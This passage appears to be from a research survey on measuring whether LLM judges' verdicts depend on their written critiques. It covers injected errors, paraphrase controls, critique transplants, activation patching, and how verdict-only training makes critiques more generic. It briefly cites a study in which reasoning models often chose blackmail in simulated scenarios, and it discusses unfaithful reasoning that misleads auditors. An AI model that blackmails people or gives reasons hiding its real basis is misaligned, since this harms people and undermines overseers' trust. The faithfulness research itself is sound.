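The closest precedent in a judge is *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), whose judge reasons in a sequence of numerical vectors instead of text. The researchers edited the rubric, the list of criteria the judge receives, and let the reasoning change as a result. For each of 398 response pairs, they prepared three rubrics that differed in one criterion: the original, a reworded version with the same meaning, and a version altered to favour a particular response. By the end of the reasoning, the altered criterion had moved the log-odds towards that response by 4.58 on average, far more than the reworded one had.

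Part of that shift came directly from the rubric, which the judge could still read. Yuan and colleagues therefore restored the original rubric but fed in the vectors the judge had produced under the altered one. The log-odds still moved by 2.75, so a large part of the effect passed through the reasoning. The wording control makes it unlikely that phrasing was responsible.

For a judge that writes critiques, the same logic gives a simple score. Let L be the log-odds of the response that the judge originally preferred, with subscripts for the edited critiques:

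score = change under error − change under paraphrase = (L − L_error) − (L − L_paraphrase) = L_paraphrase − L_error

The original log-odds cancel, so the score compares the false version with the reworded one. Here is an invented example for two checkpoints that both prefer A:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of A, original critique | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Log-odds of A, paraphrased critique | 2.6 | 2.2 |
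| Log-odds of A, critique with error | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| Change under paraphrase | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Change under error | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Score | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the late judge's change under injected errors also appears when its critiques are paraphrased without changing their meaning. The false content accounts for only 0.4, while sensitivity to wording has tripled. The injected-error result alone therefore overstates how much the late judge depends on what its critiques say, because it suggests about half the early judge's dependence.

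Rewording may favour A in one comparison and B in the next. The signed changes then cancel when averaged, so the judge looks insensitive to wording when it is inconsistent. Reporting the average absolute size of the paraphrase change would reveal this. An experimenter can also compute the score by counting changed verdicts. If 30% of verdicts change under the error and 12% under the paraphrase, the score is the difference, 18 percentage points.

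Paraphrasing can also change more than the wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models usually recovered from false facts and faulty steps, but paraphrasing, which was meant to be harmless, lowered their accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which tend to come before a model corrects itself, and shortened the remaining reasoning.

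The paraphrases rewrote all the reasoning up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed only the latest step, and this difference probably adds to the result. A fair control for a one-sentence error is a one-sentence paraphrase by the same model. In a judge's critique, the paraphrase should also preserve hedges such as "slightly better", since they are part of the assessment.

### Edits with a known correct outcome

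Even a well-chosen error does not always imply a particular verdict. If an edit adds a false claim that A is badly formatted, a careful judge could accept the claim and still prefer A for its correct order. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the final decision.

One of their four tasks is grading chemistry answers. The model marks each item of a checklist True or False, and the grade is the number of items marked True. Somov and colleagues then replaced the checklist, kept the question and the student's answer in view, and had the model write only a new grade. They made two kinds of edit:

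- A counterfactual edit puts a mistake into a correct checklist. In one example, they changed one of seven True items to False, and the model lowered its grade from 7 to 6.
- A correction replaces a faulty checklist with the right one. In another example, the corrected checklist had two True items, and the model lowered its grade from 6 to 2.

In the correction example, the model's grade did not follow from its checklist even before the edit, since the original checklist had four True items and the grade was 6. Measuring agreement only after the edit would miss this, so Somov and colleagues report how often the grade matched the checklist both before and after. The following figures are for grading and combine both kinds of edit, over 1,233 student answers.

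| Model | Matched its own checklist | Matched the edited checklist | Matched both | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 58% | 36% | 22% | 36 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 71% | 52% | 11 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 75% | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 64% | 6 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 70% | 13 points |

The gap measures how much of the apparent agreement disappears when the checklist changes. Across all 12 models, it averaged 18 points on grading and about 24 on both fact-checking and tracing code execution. Checking statements against a table had the smallest average gap, at 7 points, but only because the models' answers initially matched their own queries less than a third of the time. A small gap is therefore a good sign only when the initial agreement is high, as it was for the larger models on grading.

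Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, especially on grading and table-checking. An experimenter who only plants errors in good critiques may overestimate how often the judge would follow a corrected one. The two groups of items differ, though, because corrections apply only where the model had made a mistake, and those items may be harder.

Models can also fail to follow the checklist because they miscount. When Somov and colleagues let models pass the checklist to a tool that computed the grade, the gap on grading fell to two points or less for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Code tracing shows more clearly that a model can get the answer directly from the input. Qwen3 235B's answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. Apparently, it could compute the result from the program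 and had little need for the trace.

Somov and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that followed the edited text over the one that ignored it. For Qwen3 8B, the share of grades that matched both checklists rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the same method raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklist from 72% to 93%, but the share of cases where it agreed both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%. Accuracy and apparent consistency can evidently improve greatly without the final decision becoming more dependent on the text.

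### Letting the model answer a bad argument

The models in those experiments could write only a final decision after the edit. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) lets models keep reasoning. The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven tasks, including mathematics, code, legal questions and deciding whether a research paper deserves acceptance. For each item, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, and the model continued from there. They scored only items on which the argument opposed the position the model had taken without it.

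To pass an item, a model had to meet two conditions:

- Consistent stance: the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same position, or the text identifies the flaw that justifies a change. This must hold with and without the inserted argument.
- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the position of the model's subsequent reasoning, its final answer, or both.

Twelve open reasoning models passed 50.3% of the items overall, with scores ranging from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The average was 24% on code, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions. It was 58% on paper decisions, the task most like a judge's, although fewer than half of those items qualified for scoring. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. For example, a model might accept the flawed argument in its reasoning and then give its original answer without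 explanation.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while these models' reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
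| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the MiMo base model barely changed the score, so reinforcement learning does not always cause this decline. Han and colleagues attribute the decline to rewards that ignore whether the reasoning supports the answer. To check this, they used a publicly available reward for step-by-step reasoning to score outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models. Inconsistent outputs received a slightly higher average reward than consistent ones (0.67 versus 0.63).

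The decline suggests that reinforcement learning may also weaken a judge's dependence on its critiques, but the score would also fall if training made a model better at rejecting bad arguments. A model that explicitly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original position has a consistent stance, but it fails the test of causal influence because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. Such rejections cannot explain the inconsistencies that made up most failures across the benchmark, but the pass rates alone don't show which kind of failure grew when reinforcement learning was added.

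### Neglect or correction

The same difficulty affects any injected-error test of a judge. A competent judge should overrule a planted error, because the two lists are still in its input and it can work out again that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. If the verdict stays at A, the judge may have ignored its critique, or it may have corrected the error. A judge that corrects errors may still depend heavily on what it writes, including the correction itself.

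What the judge writes next helps separate these cases. Suppose the injected error is "9.11 is larger than 9.9". If the judge continues "so B has the right order" and chooses B, it has followed the error. If it writes "Actually, 9.9 is larger" and chooses A, it has corrected the error. If it writes "so A has the right order" without correcting the error, it seems to have ignored it.

Jia and Mu used another language model to label about 21,000 continuations from Gemma-2-9B. It labelled 28% as following the error, 27% as correcting it and 45% as ignoring it. The split between correcting and ignoring depended heavily on the labelling instructions. When Jia and Mu relabelled the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error under four different prompts, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

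Two people who independently labelled 500 continuations found the distinction much clearer, agreeing on 97.4% of them. The original labels matched their joint judgment only 76% of the time, mostly because the labelling model counted corrections that the readers could not find in the text. A stricter prompt produced labels closer to the human ones. An experimenter should therefore count a retraction only where the judge explicitly contradicts the planted claim, and check a sample by hand.

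Without this check, a judge that has become better at correcting itself could appear to depend less on its critiques. In Jia and Mu's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself undergone reinforcement learning, followed errors on hard reasoning tasks 17% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemma. They interpret this as a stronger habit of self-checking. If reinforcement learning gave a judge the same habit, injected errors would change its verdicts less even if it relied on its critiques as much as before.

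Reading for retractions does not settle every case, because models sometimes recover from an error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On grade-school problems, this silent recovery happened 55% to 78% of the time, while explicit corrections occurred less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 43% of the errors openly and another 20% silently.

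Phan and colleagues tested whether the models recovered by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again from the question. They hid the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and the models still got some answers right. At least part of the recovery must therefore have used the written reasoning, which still contained other correct information.

A similar control could work for a judge. The experimenter plants an error in the critique, hides the two responses, and asks for the verdict. If the judge chose A with the responses visible but chooses B without them, it had been using the responses to overrule its critique. This silent repair misleads an auditor as much as neglect of the critique would, because the critique supports B and the reason for choosing A is never written down.

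### Text the judge would not have written

A planted error may also leave the verdict unchanged because the judge treats it as text it did not write. Phan and colleagues found that the same models recovered from their own natural mistakes on at most 1.9% of all problems. Some of the contrast arises because natural mistakes tend to occur on problems that a model cannot solve, but other experiments have directly tested text that the model did not write.

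Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted statements into models' own turns that contradicted preferences the models normally expressed. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified such text as inserted in 9% to 35% of cases, and never wrongly flagged its own. Models often returned to their usual answer without saying that anything was wrong. Whether a model flagged the text depended mainly on a mismatch in style, and whether it returned to its usual answer depended mainly on a mismatch with its preferences. Matching the judge's style is therefore a sensible precaution, but may not stop the judge from reverting to its original verdict.

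In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of inserted text can distort a result. They studied simulated situations in which reasoning models often decide to blackmail someone, and edited the reasoning to include sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

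To get such sentences, Macar and colleagues had the model generate many continuations from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. For the sorting comparison, the experimenter would sample the judge's next sentence repeatedly until the judge wrote, unprompted, that 9.11 is larger. The error would then fit the judge's own style and reasoning. A well-trained judge may almost never make this mistake, so the method works best on comparisons that the judge sometimes gets wrong.

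The error must also appear in the judge's own critique. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrected "The answer is 3" when it appeared in a user's message about 1 + 1, but not when it appeared in the model's own turn. Comparing the two cases is also a useful check on the judge. If it identifies the error in a critique attributed to someone else but doesn't correct it in its own, it has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it.

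Judges also disregard parts of their own unaltered text. In *Cherry-pick Override*, two judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When the evidence conflicted, the judges could say so, but they sometimes ruled firmly for one side. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 such rulings, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. The lists may still have influenced the rulings, but inserted text cannot explain these cases, because the judges wrote the lists themselves.

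For planted errors, running both a forced verdict and a free continuation gives the most information. If the forced verdict moves to B, but in the free continuation the judge retracts the error and returns to A, the judge was relying on the critique and corrected it. If the verdict stays at A in both runs and the judge writes no retraction, neglect and silent repair are both still possible, and hiding the responses can help distinguish them. When the judge retracts the error, forcing a verdict just before and just after the retraction shows whether the retraction changed the verdict.

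## Transplanting critiques between comparisons

A transplant replaces the whole critique with one from elsewhere, called the donor, whereas an injected error changes only one sentence. The prompt and the two responses stay the same, and the judge gives its verdict immediately after the donor critique. Suppose the judge originally chose A and the donor argues for B. If the judge switches to B, its verdict has followed the critique. If it stays with A, it may have relied on the responses.

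No published study appears to have run this test on a judge's written critiques, so the design below is a proposal. However, researchers have tried several of its parts on other models and on judges' internal states.

### Four kinds of donor

A donor can come from the same comparison or from another one, and it can support the judge's original verdict or the opposite one. In the sorting comparison, where the judge originally chose the correct list A, the four combinations look like this:

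| Donor | Example | What a changed verdict would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparison, same verdict | A second critique of the two lists that also ends in A | The replacement itself |
| Same comparison, opposite verdict | A critique arguing that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, so B is better | Relevant reasons and a stated winner |
| Other comparison, same verdict | A critique of two poems that ends in A | The presence of irrelevant text |
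| Other comparison, opposite verdict | A critique of two poems that ends in B | A stated winner with irrelevant reasons |

"Same" and "opposite" refer to the letter of the critique's stated winner. A critique of two poems gives no reason to prefer one list of numbers over another, but it still contains the words "Response B is better". A judge that switches to B after reading it is copying the stated winner.

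The follow rate summarizes the result:

follow rate = share of verdicts that change under opposite-verdict donors − share that change under same-verdict donors

An experimenter computes this rate once with donor critiques from the same comparison and once with donor critiques from other comparisons. The difference between the two rates estimates how much relevant reasons influence the verdict beyond the effect of stating a winner.

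The subtraction is needed because a critique from another comparison can change a verdict regardless of which response the critique recommends. Suppose a judge ignores an irrelevant critique and chooses the first response by default. Every verdict that was originally B then becomes A, whichever letter the donor supports. Both shares rise equally, so the follow rate stays at zero.

Reactions of this kind can be large. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that check a single answer to a question about an image, keeping the answer fixed and varying the explanation attached to it. Plausible explanations made judges reject incorrect answers about 13 percentage points less often. Explanations from another question in the same subject area made all 14 judges more inclined to reject, and judges rejected correct answers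 30.7 points more often. The explanation was part of what the judges were assessing, so an irrelevant one was a fair reason to mark an answer down. A judge might react differently to irrelevant text in its own critique, but the experimenter has to allow for some reaction.

A judge can also dismiss text because it is obviously out of place. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers that judges were supposed to grade against. The judges' accuracy generally fell further when the replacement was random than when it was plausible, perhaps because an obvious conflict with what they knew made them disregard the reference. A low follow rate for donors from other comparisons could have the same cause, so those donors should at least cover a similar topic.

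A judge can keep its verdict after every transplant and still assess the responses poorly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of responses, one meeting a criterion and one violating it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assessed each response. Its verdict changed as intended in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and did not change in the rest. Swapping the two responses and checking whether the letter changes would reveal whether a verdict follows the responses.

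### Finding a critique for the opposite verdict

Three of the four donors are easy to collect from critiques the judge has already written. The fourth, a critique of the same comparison that supports the other verdict, is harder to get. If the judge sometimes reaches that verdict, the experimenter can sample until it does, but this restricts the test to close comparisons, where the judge's verdict is easiest to change.

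Another model can write the donor critique instead. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write misleading reasoning for multiple-choice questions that treated a chosen wrong option as correct. A separate condition only added a sentence declaring the wrong option the most appropriate. Testing a judge with both versions would help separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the stated winner. However, a critique in another model's style may influence the judge less, since Macar and colleagues found that sentences from another source can have almost no effect where a model's own sentences have a large one.

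A hint avoids that problem. The experimenter adds a note to the prompt that an expert prefers B, saves the critique the judge writes, and removes the note before the transplant. The donor critique is then in the judge's own words, though the experimenter has to discard any critique that mentions the expert. Zaman and Srivastava made the same exchange when they measured the indirect effect of a hint.

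Reversing the order of the responses would give an ambiguous result, although it looks like an even simpler source of donor critiques. With the correct list in second place, the judge writes "Response B is the bare list, and its order is right" and concludes that B is better. In the original order, where the bare list is A, a judge given this critique could choose B by copying the letter, or A by matching the description to the list. Both verdicts would depend on the critique.

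### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter transplants critiques into the same 400 comparisons at two checkpoints. The invented figures below are the shares of verdicts that change.

| Donor | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparison, same verdict | 4% | 3% |
| Same comparison, opposite verdict | 64% | 25% |
| **Follow rate, same comparison** | **60 points** | **22 points** |
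| Other comparison, same verdict | 12% | 6% |
| Other comparison, opposite verdict | 42% | 26% |
| **Follow rate, other comparisons** | **30 points** | **20 points** |
| **Gap between the two rates** | **30 points** | **2 points** |

At the early checkpoint, an irrelevant critique that names the other response has a follow rate of 30 points, and relevant reasons double that rate. At the late checkpoint, the judge still follows the stated winner in some comparisons, but relevant reasons add almost nothing, so a critique of two poems changes its verdict about as often as an argument about the numbers does.

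The gap combines four measured shares, so it is noisier than any one of them. If the four conditions are independent, its standard error is about 3.9 points at the early checkpoint and 3.4 at the late one. A fall from 30 points to 2 is far larger than these errors, but with 50 comparisons they would be nearly three times as large. The late judge may also change fewer verdicts simply because it is more confident, so the experimenter should also record the shift in log-odds towards the donor's letter.

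The late result could also arise because the judge's critiques have become vague. If the donors are the judge's own critiques, one from another comparison may then fit the two lists as well as one written for them, and the gap would close even if the verdicts still depended on the critiques. To check this, the experimenter can give the late judge critiques from the early checkpoint. If it follows them as the early judge did, training has mainly changed what the judge writes; otherwise, training has changed how it uses a critique.

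### Asking a reader to spot the mismatch

An experimenter can also measure vagueness from saved outputs, without access to the judge's weights or the ability to insert text. The experimenter shows a reader a comparison, its verdict and a critique. Half the time, the critique is the one the judge wrote for that comparison; otherwise, it comes from a different one. The reader, who can be a person or another language model, decides whether the critique matches the comparison.

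A reader who guesses will be right 50% of the time. With 200 pairings, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a score of 52% would be indistinguishable from guessing. The critiques would then be generic, with nothing tying their reasons to the responses. For example, "Response A is more accurate and better organized, while Response B contains an error" would fit thousands of comparisons.

The borrowed critique has to support the same letter as the verdict shown, or the reader could find the mismatch from the letter alone. It should also concern the same subject, just as Cai and colleagues took their mismatched explanations from the same domain to preserve its style and vocabulary. Even so, a critique that mentions decimals is easy to match to a question about decimals, whether or not it contains a reason. A harder version of the test uses a critique written for the same prompt but a different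 pair of responses, so that the reader can detect the swap only from the critique's claims about the responses.

Asking a language model to rate each critique is simpler. The prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives the model the question, both answers and the critique, and tells it which answer is better. The critique passes if it correctly identifies a substantive difference, such as a factual error in the rejected answer. It fails if it only calls the chosen answer better or more complete, or relies on differences in conciseness or formatting. This rating depends on correctness as well as specificity. A critique claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 would fail because it is wrong, even though a reader could easily match it to the sorting comparison.

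A language-model reader may also miss mismatches that a person would catch. Testing it first on critiques that people deliberately made specific would show how high a score to expect from it.

### Generic critiques that matter and specific ones that do not

A verdict can depend on a critique even when the critique is generic. Suppose the judge compares the two lists internally while writing, records only "Response A is more accurate", and bases its verdict on that sentence. A reader couldn't tell which comparison the critique came from, but changing A to B would change the verdict. Such a judge would also have a high follow rate for donor critiques from other comparisons.

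Specific reasons, on the other hand, may have little influence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examined models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, it named the conditions responsible, and the researchers then altered the patient's record to remove those conditions. The strongest model that reasoned in ordinary language reversed its decision in only 65.0% of the valid cases. Another system, LLMMatch, did so in 48.9%. Some patients may have had other disqualifying conditions that the model failed to mention, and the language model that checked the altered records can make mistakes. Still, removing the reasons given for a particular patient often made no difference. Similarly, judges in *Cherry-pick Override* ruled against evidence they had listed themselves.

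The two tests complement each other. In the worked example, suppose readers match the late judge's critiques correctly 90% of the time. The small gap between the follow rates would suggest that a critique's relevance has little effect on the judge's verdicts. If readers score 52%, the gap could be small because the donor critiques are too generic. Whether training on verdicts makes critiques more generic is a separate question that requires measurements during training.

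### Reasoning exchanged between questions

The closest experiment to transplanting critiques between comparisons used ordinary question answering. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) randomly exchanged written reasoning between four-option MMLU questions. They tested four models that write from left to right, after fine-tuning them on a set of logic problems.

| Model | Answers that changed | Accuracy with own reasoning | Accuracy after the exchange |
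|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.3% | 75.2% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1% | 75.2% | 25.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.9% | 70.5% | 23.7% |

Written reasoning clearly affected these models' answers, but the models may have either copied the answer letter or guessed at random. A model that copied its letter from unrelated reasoning would change about 75% of its answers and be right about 25% of the time. Llama 2 and Falcon 3 came very close to both figures, but random guessing would produce the same figures, and the published results do not separate donors by the letter they supported. Comparing donors that support the model's original verdict with donors that support the opposite one would settle this, because only a copying model would change its answer much more often with the opposite-verdict donors.

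Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the models that reason in numerical vectors instead of words. Exchanging the vectors changed only 8% to 23% of answers and lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points, as would be expected if the answers barely depended on the reasoning.

Vectors sometimes have more effect. Yuan and colleagues gave their judge vectors carried over from an altered rubric. These had little effect when the researchers supplied only the beginning of the sequence, but the effect grew as they supplied more of it. This is the closest thing to a transplant in a judge, but nobody can read the vectors directly as a critique, and every donor came from the same comparison.

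*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) gave an untrained judge a stronger model's critiques of the comparisons it was judging, and the judge became more accurate. Those critiques presumably tended to favour the better response, so the judge could have improved just by choosing whichever response they favoured.

### Transplants in diffusion language models

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, ran the published experiment most like the proposed one. They used three diffusion language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, starting with those where its predictions are most confident.

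The task consisted of 150 four-option questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different passages. Each response had space for evidence, a 64-token rationale and a one-letter answer. The experiment went as follows:

1. At step 2 of 32, the researchers inserted either correct evidence or a corrupted version in which a wrong option replaced the right answer.
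2. At step 24, they replaced the rationale with a donor and blanked the answer.
3. The model filled in the blanks again, with its original evidence still in view.

The experiment used five donors. The self donor was a rationale written with the same evidence, and the opposite donor was one written for the same question with the other evidence. The absent donor was a rationale the model wrote after being told that no evidence was available. The shuffled donor contained the opposite donor's tokens in random order. The masked donor was blank, so the model wrote a new rationale before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers, combined over the three models.

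| Donor | Correct evidence in view | Corrupted evidence in view |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| Opposite | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| Absent | 61.8% | 35.1% |
| Shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| Masked | 96.9% | 9.1% |

Compared with the self donor, the opposite donor lowered accuracy by 16.4 points when the evidence was correct and raised it by 19.1 points when the evidence was corrupted. The average size of these two changes, 17.8 points, is the nearest equivalent to a follow rate. It ranged from 14.7 to 20.7 points across the three models.

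Liao and Li also report a larger effect, 28.3 points, when they compare the opposite donor with its shuffled version. More than a third of that arises because models given a shuffled rationale followed the evidence more closely than models given their own. Shuffling also makes the text less fluent, as Liao and Li point out, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning.

The 17.8 figure may be too low, because Liao and Li classified donors by the evidence behind them rather than by the answer they argued for. Even with correct evidence and the matching rationale, the models were right only 70.4% of the time, so some donors probably supported the wrong side. In a judge experiment, classifying donors by their verdict would avoid this problem.

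Parts of the design do not carry over to a judge that writes from left to right. A diffusion model can fill in its answer first and then write a rationale to fit it. In a separate arithmetic task, LLaDA had filled in its answer by step 2 in 78% of cases. A judge that writes its critique first may already encode a verdict internally, but it has not yet written one. A diffusion model's donor rationale can also be partly blank when it is transplanted, and the model then has to complete it, whereas a judge would receive a finished critique.

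The masked donor corresponds to removing a judge's whole critique and letting it write a new one, not to forcing an immediate verdict. This helps explain why answers followed the evidence most closely under masking. Shuffling a judge's critique would work, but a critique from another comparison is a better control because it lacks relevant reasons and still reads naturally. Liao and Li took all their donors from the same question, so their results do not show how a fluent but irrelevant rationale affects a model's answer.

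### Transplanting activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, transplanted judges' internal activations instead of text. They ran each judge on a comparison, then again with the two responses swapped. They took the swapped run's activations at the position where the judge gives its verdict, copied them into the original run, and let the computation finish. They repeated this at ten depths in the network, for 41 open-weight judges and 8 to 12 comparisons per judge.

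In the median judge, the copy began to change most verdicts 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict could not be read directly from the activations until about 91%. Later layers can evidently act on information before it takes a form that resembles the final answer.

These judges do not appear to have written a critique before giving a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram took the verdict from the probabilities of the verdict labels and describe no step in which the judge gives reasons. They list about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which may be the share of cases where a judge settled on a verdict before reasoning. Without an account of how they measured it, the figure is weak evidence of whether verdicts depend on critiques.

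Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial items make the worse response look better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The activations therefore contained information about the better response, and the separate copying experiment showed that changing activations changes verdicts. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram decline to claim that the judges used the information the classifier found to form their verdicts. Their results give some reason for this caution, because the depth at which copying changed a judge's verdict did not predict how much the classifier improved on that judge.

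To adapt the method to a judge that writes critiques, one could copy only the activations at the critique's tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did something similar for single reasoning steps, which let them leave the text unchanged. But a judge can draw on both responses while it processes each word of its critique, so those activations may also carry information that isn't in the text. A change in the verdict would show that something passed through those positions, but not that the written reasons caused the change. Transplanting the text moves only the words, so it tests more directly whether the verdict depends on what an auditor can read.

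## Judges measured during training on verdicts alone

Several research groups have compared judges before and after verdict-only training, and one published curves that track critiques through a whole run. They scored critiques against the reasons that people or a stronger model gave for the same comparison. On most of these scores, the critiques got worse while the verdicts got slightly better. These results describe the content of critiques, so they are only indirect evidence of whether verdicts depend on them.

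### How rationale consistency works

Rationale consistency is the share of human experts' reasons that a judge's critique recovers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduced it, using comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained why they preferred one response. The scoring goes like this:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into separate, specific reasons and drops vague or duplicate ones. The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven reasons each, 4.4 on average.
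2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict. Every judge lists the same number of reasons, for example five.
3. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that locates the same problem scores 1, while a remark that a response is "illogical", without saying where, scores 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit several times. The comparison's score is the total for the best set of matches, divided by the number of human reasons.

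Rationale consistency is the average of these scores. In one comparison, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators gave four reasons: Response A never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over the limit, and Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B, but o3 recovered three of the four reasons and o3-mini recovered none. o3-mini credited B for its emoji and for the heading "Under 100 Characters", without counting any characters.

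The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, so a low score is normal. The measure looks fairly stable, since scores barely changed when a stronger model did the matching, and models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

### The fall in rationale consistency

The researchers then used GRPO and the HelpSteer3 training data to train Qwen3 judges with 14 and 30 billion parameters. One run rewarded only the verdict. A matched run multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned no reward.

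| Judge | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Verdict-only training lowered the score by 16% on HelpSteer3 and by 30% on creative writing. If scores vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.25, both falls are roughly three standard errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out because the table gives only one result per reward.

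The training curves plot the reward for reasons over the course of training. This reward is average precision, which also depends on where the matches appear in the judge's list. With four human reasons and matches in first and third place, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. With the same two matches in fourth and fifth place, it is 0.16. In the verdict-only run, this score fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other run, while the verdict rewards of the two runs stayed almost identical. Part of that gap comes from the other judge improving.

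On two outside benchmarks, however, the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% when its training had rewarded reasons as well as verdicts, compared with 76.8% when it had rewarded verdicts alone. Better critiques may have led to better verdicts, but the extra supervision could also have improved the judge's direct reading of the responses.

To see what had replaced the lost reasons, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to check each reason for seven flaws. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97% under verdict-only training. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check against the responses also became more common. When the reward included reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%.

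The researchers infer that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. That may be right, but the flaw rates don't establish it. In the sorting comparison, "Response A has the numbers in the right order" counts as one-sided praise, but a judge could still base its verdict on that sentence.

### Scoring the criteria separately

Judges that write rubrics show a similar decline. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to list criteria, mark each as favouring A, B or neither, and then give a verdict. For the sorting comparison, a good rubric would include "lists the numbers in descending order", marked as favouring A, and "answers in a full sentence", marked as favouring B.

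This format allows two scores, which rationale consistency combines. Process consistency measures how well the judge's criteria match those in the human feedback. Local accuracy measures how often the judge marks the right response on the matching criteria.

The judge first learned the format by imitating 20,000 evaluations from a larger model, and the "before" figures below were measured after that stage. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 steps on 5,000 comparisons that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. All figures below are percentages on HelpSteer3's validation set.

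| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Verdict reward only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| With rubric guidance | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| With a criterion reward | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| With both (STEP-GRM) | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

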